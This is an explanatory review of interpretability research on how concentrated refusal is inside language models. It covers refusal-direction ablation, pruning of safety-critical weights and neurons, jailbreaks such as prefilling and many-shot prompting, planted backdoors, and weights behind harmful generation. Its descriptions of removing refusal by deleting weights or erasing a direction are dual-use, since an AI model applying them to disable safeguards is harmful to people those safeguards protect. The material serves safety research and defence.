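# Does weight sparsity concentrate or scatter the circuits behind safety behaviour?

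## What does it mean for a safety behaviour to be concentrated in a network?

Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Some of those weights cause the model to refuse.

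Weight sparsity is the share of a model's weights that are exactly zero. In an ordinary, dense model, almost every weight is nonzero. Developers can raise sparsity by training a model under a rule that holds most of its weights at zero, or by pruning, which sets weights to zero after training. Either method might concentrate the circuits behind refusal in fewer parts of the network, leave them as spread out as before, or scatter them further.

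Concentrating a safety mechanism in a few parts of a network leaves less for an auditor to read and for an attacker to break. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of models through their internal computations), point out that a published account of a refusal mechanism could help an attacker write requests that do not trigger it. If anyone can download the weights, an attacker can also delete the parts that produce refusals. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, call this dependence on few parts a structural weakness. They propose retraining the model while gradually removing the critical neurons, so that other neurons have to take over. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a similar defence that also switches off further neurons at random to keep refusal from settling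 into a new small group. Other researchers are trying to make mechanisms as compact as possible so that they can read them. It is hard to see how a single open model could fully satisfy both aims.

### Inside a transformer

A weight sets how strongly one neuron's output affects another's input. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. A weight of zero means the two neurons are not connected. In a dense network each neuron connects to thousands of others, whereas OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes networks in which each has only a few dozen connections.

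Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running list the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. The other block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, contains most of what people mean by neurons, and it transforms the information at each token separately. If h is the stream on entering a layer, the update runs in two steps:

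h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream's final value is the original token's numbers plus everything the blocks added. We can therefore ask what any one part added. (This leaves out a rescaling step that does not matter here.)

A circuit is a subset of the model's parts (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses about the finest grain available. Each node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point at which a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. One circuit in the paper, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark.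 One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, a second distinguishes single marks from double ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Other researchers use whole attention heads or whole MLP blocks as nodes, so a ten-node circuit in one study may contain more neurons and channels than a thousand-node circuit in another.

To test whether a part of the network matters for a behaviour, researchers ablate (disable) it and observe how the behaviour changes. They might set the part's activation to zero or freeze it at its average value. Freezing it, called mean ablation, gives the rest of the network a typical input instead of a missing one. The part's effect is the model's task score with the part intact minus its score with the part disabled.

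Ablation can support two claims about a circuit. The circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails when researchers disable only the circuit, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they disable everything else. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests, but a circuit can easily pass one and fail the other. Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each trigger a refusal. Each group is then sufficient, but neither is necessary. A part can also be necessary while explaining very little, as a lamp may need a fuse that doesn't explain how it produces light. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

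The two tests roughly match the needs of an attacker and an auditor. An attacker needs only a necessary part, a bottleneck whose loss stops the model from refusing. An auditor who wants to know when the model will refuse needs something close to the whole mechanism, including backup routes. So refusal could be easy to remove and still hard to audit. If deleting a few neurons stops the model from refusing, that is good evidence of a bottleneck but much weaker evidence that those neurons contain the mechanism.

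### Superposition

Counting the neurons that take part in refusal is difficult in a dense model because most neurons seem to have more than one job. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they become active for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions.

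Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a network small enough to draw. They trained it to squeeze five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them afterwards. When all the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. (The sparsity in this experiment belongs to the data, in that each feature is rarely present. It is not weight sparsity.)

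Sharing causes interference. Only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so the five overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. The network can filter out most of this interference as long as features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case with two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a simple nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference.

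In a language model, one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has channels. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the channels by about a hundred to one, and they all communicate through the same stream, so they must share its limited room. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors proposed that the dense networks people use are noisy simulations of much larger, sparse ones. This idea motivates sparse training. If dense networks are tangled because each packs a big sparse network into a small space, then a network with more neurons and far fewer connections might learn the untangled version directly.

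Superposition would mean that "refusal neurons" also do unrelated work, so a list of them would overlap with the lists for other behaviours. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that even a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also be polysemantic in a network that has plenty of dimensions and keeps its features perpendicular, if those features lie at an angle to the neurons. Each neuron is then active for several features. A mechanism could therefore look scattered over thousands of neurons but be compact in other coordinates.

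The choice of unit matters for refusal because researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers models towards or away from refusing. A direction is a fixed pattern across the channels, so it counts as one object if the unit is a direction, but possibly as thousands if the unit is a channel. Anyone who claims that refusal is concentrated therefore needs to state the unit. Barez and colleagues also warn that finding such a direction does not show that the model represents refusal only in that form.

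### Three things that researchers call sparse

Much of the confusion on this subject comes from one word.

Gao and colleagues use "weight-sparse" for models trained with a limit on how many weights can be nonzero, so the network learns its circuits under that limit. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They tighten the limit over the first half of training until, in their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

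Pruning starts from a dense model that has already learned its circuits. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, for example, Zhang (2026) prunes image-recognition transformers with Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and input activation. Pruning can set any number of weights to zero, but the pruned model inherits its organisation from a network trained without pressure to use few connections.

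Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call safety alignment "highly sparse" in yet another sense, meaning that it depends on a small subset of the model's neurons. Earlier attacks had found that a few thousand neurons in a dense model are critical to its refusals, and that deleting them makes the model comply with harmful requests with little loss of general ability. Before the attack, the model may have no zero weights at all.

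Results of that last kind are the most common in safety research, but each describes a single dense model, so by themselves they can't show what weight sparsity does. Testing whether sparsity concentrates refusal requires comparing models that differ in sparsity but are otherwise as alike as possible. Gao and colleagues made such a comparison and found circuits about 16 times smaller in the sparse model, but they studied simple choices in Python code and mention refusal only as a target for later work.

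Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, but they are still weight-dense because almost all of their weights are nonzero.

### Four measures of concentration

Suppose researchers have extracted a refusal circuit from each of two models and want to know which is more concentrated. They could reasonably count any of these:

- the number of weights in the circuit;
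- the circuit's share of the surviving weights, that is, of all the nonzero weights in the model;
- the number of nodes in the circuit, for instance neurons;
- the spread over layers, which is the number of layers that contain some part of the circuit.

These measures can disagree, as an example with invented figures shows. A dense model has 1,000,000 weights, and some behaviour uses 10,000 of them, on 200 neurons across eight layers. Pruning then removes 70% of the weights evenly, so the circuit loses the same fraction as the rest of the network, and we assume the behaviour survives. A second model, trained sparse with 30,000 nonzero weights in all, produces the same behaviour with 600 weights on 12 neurons in three layers.

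| | Dense model | After 70% pruning | Trained sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights in the whole model | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Weights in the circuit | 10,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Share of surviving weights | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Neurons in the circuit | 200 | 200 | 12 |
| Layers containing part of the circuit | 8 | 8 | 3 |

Measured by the number of weights, pruning has made the behaviour more than three times as concentrated. The other measures have not changed. The circuit shrank only in proportion to the whole model, and someone who wants to understand it still has 200 neurons to explain. All 200 would be expected to remain even if pruning removed weights at random. Each neuron began with 50 circuit weights on average, and a neuron with that many would have about a one in fifty million chance of losing them all.

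The sparse-trained model's circuit is far more concentrated in weights, neurons and layers. But its share of the surviving weights has doubled, so by that measure alone it looks the most diffuse of the three. The share is useful for checking whether pruning removed proportionally more or less of a circuit than of the rest of the same network. It is a poor way to compare models with very different total numbers of surviving weights. The number of neurons and the number of connections between them matter most for reading a circuit, and the sparse-trained model has far fewer of both.

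The results for Zhang's image models are close to the middle column. The circuits behind individual image classes had about a third as many weights after 70% pruning and about a ninth as many after 90%, but their share of the surviving weights rose from 22.8% in the dense model to 24.2% and 24.9%. The share of the model's nodes they used also rose slightly, from 15.0% to 15.8% at both pruning levels. Someone who saw only the drop in weights would conclude that the circuits had become much simpler. Zhang counts nodes because those are what a reader has to interpret, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges to get their 16-fold figure.

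A circuit can also be concentrated by other measures but spread across layers. The quotation-mark circuit is tiny, but its two neurons are in layer 0 and its attention head is in layer 10, so a reader has to follow the signal through the residual stream across all the layers in between.

Comparisons of circuit size also need a fixed standard of performance, because a circuit can always be made smaller if it is allowed to perform worse. Gao and colleagues prune each circuit to the same target error on its task. Zhang prunes circuits to the same level of agreement with their source models' decisions. This is stricter in one respect, because a circuit that gives right answers where its model gives wrong ones no longer describes that model.

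None of the four metrics measures how much else the same parts do. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 give an auditor reason to doubt that "quote detector" fully describes the neuron. They are also where side effects would come from if someone tried to delete the behaviour and keep the rest of the model working.

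## How concentrated is refusal in ordinary dense models?

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the weights behind refusal in two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat. When they deleted the weights that scored highest for refusal in the smaller model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary language tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would achieve. Many of the weights that mattered most for refusal were also needed for general language use.

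To separate the two, they scored every weight twice. The score estimates how much the model's predictions on a set of texts would change if that weight were zero. One set paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Wei and colleagues took the weights that ranked high on the refusals and struck out any that also ranked high on the helpful answers. Less than 3% of the model's weights remained. Without them the model answered nearly every harmful request, and its average accuracy stayed above 0.5. (The paper calls these weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix.)

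The 3% measures only the part of the refusal mechanism that Wei and colleagues could delete without badly damaging the model's other abilities. Recognising a harmful request depends on general language comprehension, and the subtraction excludes any weight used for both. There may be many such weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, looked at neurons instead of single weights and also found that a small set controls safety, but that set overlapped heavily with the neurons behind helpfulness.

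### The refusal direction

In the same year, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, described refusal without counting weights or neurons. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a chat model, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

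A single pair of requests would give a poor estimate of r, because a request for bomb-making instructions differs from a request for a bread recipe in many ways besides its harmfulness. Averaging over a hundred or more requests of each kind cancels most differences in topic and wording, leaving mainly what the harmful requests have in common. The position of the model's activation along r is then a single number for any new request, and it tends to be higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

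A difference between average activations is only a correlation. Arditi and colleagues found causal evidence by changing activations along that direction while the model ran, in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. By the standards of an ablation test, the direction is therefore necessary for refusal, and adding it is enough to cause one.

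The decision to refuse passes through a single direction, which is a striking degree of concentration, but this doesn't show how many blocks contribute to that direction. Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so a high score along r might come from one block or from small contributions by fifty.

Li and Kim (2024) hypothesise in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model little more than whether to fulfil or refuse a request. This suggests a bottleneck, because a yes-or-no choice needs only one number, which a few components could be enough to set. They sorted a model's units into those critical for safety, those critical for usefulness, those that serve both, and redundant ones. In two Llama models, pruning the safety-critical units, 1.3–1.4% of the total, sharply weakened safety. The hypothesis seems plausible for the choice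 itself, but less so for recognising harm, which must draw on a great deal of what the model knows about poisons, fraud and so on.

Later work also suggests that a single direction doesn't fully describe refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities, and reports a different direction for each, with safety refusals clustering together. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core plus smaller features that affect the style of the refusal. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), other researchers have found families of directions that can each control refusal, and have separated a direction for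 recognising harm from one for refusing. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) suppress the refusal while the model's activations still register the request as harmful. Even a minimal description of refusal therefore probably needs more than one direction, though not many more.

### Which blocks build the direction?

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the network feeds the bottleneck. In each of four open chat models, with about 2 to 24 billion parameters, they found the layer where steering against the refusal direction suppressed refusal most effectively. The 27 to 39 components before that layer are the attention and MLP blocks of every earlier layer, plus the token embedding. They first steered the outputs of all these components at once, then dropped components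 from the intervention one at a time for as long as most of the effect survived.

| Model | Components kept | Share of upstream components | Steering effect retained | Effect of steering only the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13 of 27 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 10 of 35 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

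The effect percentages are relative to the effect of steering the residual stream directly at the chosen layer, so one of them can exceed 100%.

The last column, which shows the effect of steering only the excluded components, is the most informative. If the components in the second column contained everything that matters, steering the others would do nothing. It does almost nothing in Gemma2-2B and Phi4-Mini, but in Qwen3-4B the 28 excluded components still deliver about a third of the effect. By the share of components kept, Qwen3-4B has the most concentrated refusal of the four models, but its excluded components also have the largest effect. Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2 encode refusal more redundantly.

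The other models also had plenty of redundancy. At the start of the search, leaving any single component out of the intervention made almost no difference in any of the four models. Bottlenecks appeared only after the search had removed the alternatives.

Siu and colleagues also report that restricting the intervention to the 51–54% of residual stream channels where the refusal direction has its largest entries kept 86–99% of the full effect. They read this as a second level of sparsity. I doubt that it shows much concentration, because they chose enough channels to cover 95% of the direction's squared length, and a direction with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution would need about 55% of its channels to cover as much. Their control experiment, in which randomly rotated directions failed to steer the model, doesn't resolve this doubt, because a rotated refusal direction is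 a different direction and would probably fail even with every channel included.

The 10 to 13 components are sufficient only in the sense that intervening on them is enough to stop a model from refusing. Siu and colleagues did not test whether those components could still produce a refusal with the rest of the network disabled. The selected components account for only 50–63% of the refusal direction at the chosen layer, and the rest comes from many small contributions that the search discarded.

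### Can a small circuit refuse by itself?

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of each model with the rest disabled. They attached an on-off switch to every attention head and neuron, then trained the switches to find a small subnetwork that still refuses harmful requests and a large one that keeps the model's general abilities but no longer refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small subnetwork contained 0.32% of the attention heads, or about three out of 1,024, and 1.38% of the neurons. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that drew an answer the safety classifier Llama Guard judged unsafe, was 0%. Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, needed 0.87% of its heads and 9.10% of its neurons, more than six times Llama's share of neurons, for a rate of 2.3%.

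These are the smallest figures for anything like a complete refusal circuit, but they may be misleading, because a network that has lost more than 98% of its neurons may be unable to write a harmful answer at all. If it produces gibberish, or refuses every request including harmless ones, Llama Guard will still find nothing unsafe. Results on a second set of harmful requests, unlike those used to find the circuit, hint at this problem. The full Llama model had an attack success rate of 7.9%, whereas the extracted circuit again scored 0%. A faithful copy of the mechanism should reproduce some of the model's mistakes. Yu and colleagues dismiss a similarly perfect score elsewhere in the paper as the product of a collapsed model. Their safety results for the extracted circuit do not include a test on harmless requests, which would have shown whether the circuit detects harm or refuses everything.

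Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used a less disruptive test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted edges, which in their study are the paths by which one attention or MLP output contributes to a later one. Each of these edges involves many weights, unlike the edges in Gao and colleagues' sparse models. They kept the rest of the network running and erased only the refusal direction from it, so its other abilities remained mostly intact.

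Under those conditions, 699 of 260,956 edges (0.27%) could rebuild the refusal signal, recovering 98.8% of the model's normal position along the direction. Turning that signal into words took a larger circuit, with 8,000 edges (4.12% of those after the chosen layer) needed to carry 87% of the effect of steering against refusal. The most direct evidence on behaviour came from a separately assembled circuit of 10,699 edges running from input to output. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu kept only those edges in their normal state, the model refused 91% of 64 harmful prompts, compared with 98% for the intact model and 31% when the whole network ran without the direction. When they disturbed only those edges, it refused 3%.

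That circuit is nearly both necessary and sufficient, but only when everything except refusal still works. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also warn against assuming, as is common in this literature, that the circuit that carries the effect of steering is the one that produces refusal without steering. Siu and colleagues selected components entirely by their response to an intervention, so the warning applies to those components.

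### Attention or MLP?

Researchers disagree about whether attention or MLP layers matter more. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) locates safety neurons in attention layers, while other researchers have found them in MLP layers. In an extreme case of concentration, *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that one MLP neuron can control refusal in each of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

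The strongest evidence that refusal depends on the MLP blocks comes from a transplant experiment. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one was safety-trained. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted how many harmful requests the hybrid refused. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so the original models scored 100% and 0% by construction.

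In the largest test, on 100 harmful prompts, a hybrid with all the trained MLP weights refused 61, and one with all the trained attention weights refused 8. The MLP hybrid refused at least 2.7 times as many prompts on every benchmark and in both model pairs. It also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid, so the trained MLP weights brought mistaken refusals as well as useful ones.

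Transplanting the MLP blocks produced 61 refusals in the 100-prompt test and transplanting the attention blocks produced 8, but in that architecture the MLP blocks also hold about seven times as many weights. Although refusals needn't grow in proportion to the number of weights copied, this is roughly the ratio we would expect if safety training had spread refusal evenly over both. The experiment shows that most of the transferable refusal is in the MLP blocks, but gives no clear sign that it is denser there.

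Zong and colleagues then transplanted MLP weights in groups of four layers. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches for the best group to start with, which they take as evidence that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. The pattern is suggestive, but the margins are small. In two of the searches, layers 8–11 tied for the most refusals and won only on a tie-break, and in one of those two, no group produced any refusals. On the larger set of prompts, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the runner-up, layers 20–23, produced 11.

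The way the groups combined is more revealing. Here are the refusals out of 100 as Zong and colleagues added one group after another, choosing the most helpful remaining group each time:

| Groups of MLP layers transplanted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

Each of the first four groups of transplanted weights added 10 to 16 refusals, so refusal does not sit in one place. Adding the seventh group reduced the total by 3. Refusals also fell after a transplant in five of the six smaller searches. In the most severe case, a hybrid of the second pair went from 8 refusals out of 30 to 4 when one more group of safety-trained weights was added. The blocks evidently depend on each other, so no block has a fixed share of refusal. The two kinds of block also depend on each other. The MLP transplant alone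 produced 61 refusals and the attention transplant alone produced 8, so at least 31 of the 100 required both.

This partly explains the disagreement. When Siu and colleagues measured how much each block contributes to the refusal direction, attention blocks made the largest single contributions in all four models. Attention blocks also did the most to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while many MLP blocks pushed towards refusal regardless of the request. But every selected set contained more MLP blocks than attention blocks, by 8 to 5 in Gemma2-2B and 9 to 2 in Phi4-Mini. A researcher who looks for the strongest individual signal will therefore tend to identify attention blocks, while one who adds up contributions will tend to identify MLP blocks.

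The transplant experiment measures which weights safety training had to change, which may not include all the weights that refusal uses. An untrained partner's attention blocks may already gather the information that a request is about, say, explosives. If so, transplanting trained attention weights would add little even though attention is essential to refusal.

Deletion studies also favour MLPs because safety weights there are easier to delete without damaging the model. Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety overlapped less with those most important for general ability in MLP layers than in attention layers. Yu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Llama model, where removing 0.32% of the neurons raised the attack success rate to 96.1%, while removing 8.89% of the attention heads alone raised it to only 60.2%. Part of that contrast comes from the size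 of the unit, since removing a whole attention head is much less precise than removing a neuron. This evidence doesn't imply that refusal is confined to one kind of block, and the missing 31 refusals suggest that it isn't.

### Why the figures run from under 1% to nearly half

The published shares are hard to compare because almost everything about the measurements differs.

| Study | What it counts | What the selected parts can do | Share |
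|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | single weights | removing them stops most refusals | under 3% |
| Li and Kim | neuron-level units | removing them sharply weakens safety | 1.3–1.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama | heads; neurons | keeping only them prevents unsafe answers | 0.32%; 1.38% |
| Yu and colleagues, Llama | heads; neurons | removing them stops most refusals | 3.03%; 0.79% |
| Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu | edges before the chosen layer | rebuilding the refusal signal | 0.27% |
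| Siu and colleagues | attention and MLP blocks | steering only them stops most refusals | 28–48% |

The choice of unit probably accounts for most of the range. Suppose 1% of a model's neurons produce refusals and are spread evenly across its MLP blocks. Each block in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 14,000 neurons, so every block would contain around 140 that produce refusals, and a researcher counting blocks could report a share of 100%. The 28–48% reported by Siu and colleagues and the 1.38% reported by Yu and colleagues might therefore describe equally compact mechanisms.

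The two rows for Yu and colleagues use the same model and method, but the results differ depending on whether researchers keep the selected parts or remove them. The removal test selected about nine times as many heads as the test that kept them, and roughly half as many neurons. One would expect the removal test to select fewer of both, since removal needs only a bottleneck. It may have selected more heads because the training of the switches could trade heads against neurons.

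How concentrated refusal looks also depends on when the search stops. Siu and colleagues varied their stopping rules and got sets ranging from 20% to 56% of upstream components. In three of the four models, going down to 20–24% of the components lowered attack success by 13 to 20 percentage points compared with the standard setting. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the relevant effect. Their two-part circuit passed that threshold at 10,699 edges, but 2,699 edges were enough for 70%, so a 70% threshold would have made refusal look about four times as concentrated.

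The studies measure refusal differently. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response lacked certain stock phrases of rejection. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether the response was unsafe. Zong and colleagues read the responses and counted only explicit rejections on grounds of harm. A damaged model that answers every request with nonsense would count as no longer refusing under the phrase test, but as safe under the classifier test. Damage can therefore make a set of weights look necessary under one test and sufficient under the other. Wei and colleagues guarded against this by also measuring accuracy on ordinary tasks. Even so, a model that no longer refuses may not be able to write a usable harmful answer, since that is a separate ability.

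### A baseline for judging sparsity

Small shares mean little without a comparison, since a few percent of a model's parts might be enough for almost any behaviour. Only a couple of these studies offer a comparison within the same model. Yu and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training it to behave in a certain way whenever a secret phrase appeared. Removing 0.42% of the neurons disabled a backdoor that triggered refusals, while removing 0.32% disabled ordinary refusal. By that measure, refusal learned in extensive safety training was about as easy to remove as a backdoor learned from 1,000 examples.

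Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared refusal with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rebuilding the sycophancy signal at the same layer took a connected circuit of 16,451 edges, compared with 699 for refusal. The two experiments disturbed the model in different ways, so the exact ratio may not mean much, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that refusal is unusually compact at that stage. Later in the network, the circuit that carried steering to the output was larger for refusal (8,000 edges) than for sycophancy (2,998), but the sycophancy intervention acted at a later layer, which left fewer edges for it to pass through.

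I think dense models already have a narrow bottleneck for the decision to refuse, and that small groups of weights or neurons can control it. The evidence that the mechanism behind that bottleneck is compact is much weaker. In the models that Siu and colleagues studied, between a quarter and a half of the upstream blocks contributed substantially, with further signal elsewhere, and the safety-trained blocks in the transplant experiment worked properly only in certain combinations. The mechanism's redundancy also varies a great deal between models, which is another reason to compare a sparse model only with a closely matched dense one.

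Weight sparsity can hardly make a single direction more concentrated, although pruning might damage the direction or change its effect. If sparsity concentrates refusal, then fewer neurons and blocks should be involved in detecting harm and producing the refusal signal, and the rest of the model should be less able to refuse without them. A sparse model whose refusals depend on 1% of its weights would not differ from what has already been found in dense models. Any comparison between a sparse model and its dense counterpart would also have to use the same unit, stopping rule and test of refusal.

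## Is the ability to write harmful text concentrated too, and what concentrates it?

A jailbreak that stops a model from refusing helps an attacker only if the model can then write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind that ability in three dense chat models, one from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Deleting about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced its ability to write harmful answers, even with refusal disabled.

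### Finding the weights

Orgad and colleagues started with 412 harmful requests. The chat models would have refused most of them, so copies with refusal disabled wrote the answers.

The next step was to score every weight w by its effect on those answers. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a harmful answer, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write it. The score, averaged over all the answers, is

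score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases, so setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w, which is the score with its sign reversed. If w is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deleting the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1. The weights with the most negative scores therefore do the most to make harmful answers likely. Wei and colleagues had used the absolute value of a similar score, which doesn't distinguish weights that promote an answer from weights that suppress it.

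To protect the model's other abilities, Orgad and colleagues also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Here they did ignore the sign, because a weight can matter to general ability in either direction. As Wei and colleagues had done for refusal, they then struck out the overlap and deleted the rest of the first set:

(top q% of weights for harmful answers) − (top p% of weights for ordinary answers)

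They protected generously, with a second set 10 to 18 times as large as the first.

The experiment can show that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. The 0.0005% figure leaves out most of the weights that harmful answers share with other outputs, which are those used for grammar, chemistry and planning. Wei and colleagues' figure for refusal also leaves out most of the shared weights.

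### How much of the ability disappears

Orgad and colleagues graded answers with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives a score near 1 only if an answer complies and contains specific, useful information. They disabled refusal and used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. On requests from the same collection as the original 412, pruning could lower the score by 92–97% while reducing accuracy on a trivia test by at most ten percentage points.

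Pruning had a weaker effect on new material. On 150 requests from a different collection, the pruned Llama model averaged 0.35 under the same two attacks, compared with 0.67 before pruning. The pruned Qwen models averaged 0.13 and 0.46. Another attack fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. With 16 such exchanges, pruning did not help Llama, which scored 0.245 after pruning and 0.218 before. The pruned Qwen models never scored above 0.05 under that attack.

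Training the pruned models on only 30 harmful examples also restored part of the ability. Many of the recovered answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a real harmful answer but little an attacker could use, and StrongREJECT tended to score them too high. Still, the deleted weights are necessary only if the model isn't trained further. The knowledge behind harmful answers survives in the remaining weights, and a little training can partly restore the model's access to it.

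In one control experiment, deleting randomly chosen weights of similar size from the same matrices had almost no effect, so the result depends on which weights are deleted. In another, deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmfulness, but by less. This suggests that importance declines gradually down the ranking, rather than that the chosen weights form a module with a sharp boundary.

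### One mechanism for many kinds of harm?

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the deleted weights were a collection of small, separate mechanisms, one for malware, one for hate speech and so on. They deleted weights found from one category of harm and measured the effect on another, excluding any request that belonged to both. Deleting the weights found from malware requests substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and deleting weights found from the other categories had the same kind of effect. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with a set found from trivia answers.

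Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as dangerous medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Deleting weights identified using one such dataset reduced the effect, often even in models trained on a different one. Deleting the weights behind answers to harmful requests reduced it only occasionally, so the two kinds of bad behaviour seem to share only some of their weights.

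Orgad and colleagues tested whether any ability would look compact under this method by applying it to factual knowledge, using trivia answers in place of harmful ones. Factual accuracy and harmful generation fell roughly together, so the method could not isolate factual knowledge. This shows that not every ability looks compact under the method, but factual recall is about as general an ability as a language model has. A narrow, harmless skill such as writing legal contracts would have been a harder test, and Orgad and colleagues accept that the method may cleanly isolate other abilities.

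Harmful generation is not perfectly separate from harmless behaviour either. After pruning, the Llama model refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of them but began 73% of its replies with an apology. General benchmarks largely miss this damage, which affects harmless topics close to the ones models learn to refuse.

### Refusing and writing can fail separately

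When Orgad and colleagues deleted the harmful-generation weights from the Llama model, its harmfulness score under prefilling fell from 0.55 to 0.04, while its refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Deleting refusal weights instead cut the refusal rate to 6%, and the model's answers to harmful requests had an average harmfulness score of 0.73. The model can therefore lose either the ability to refuse or the ability to write harmful text while keeping the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

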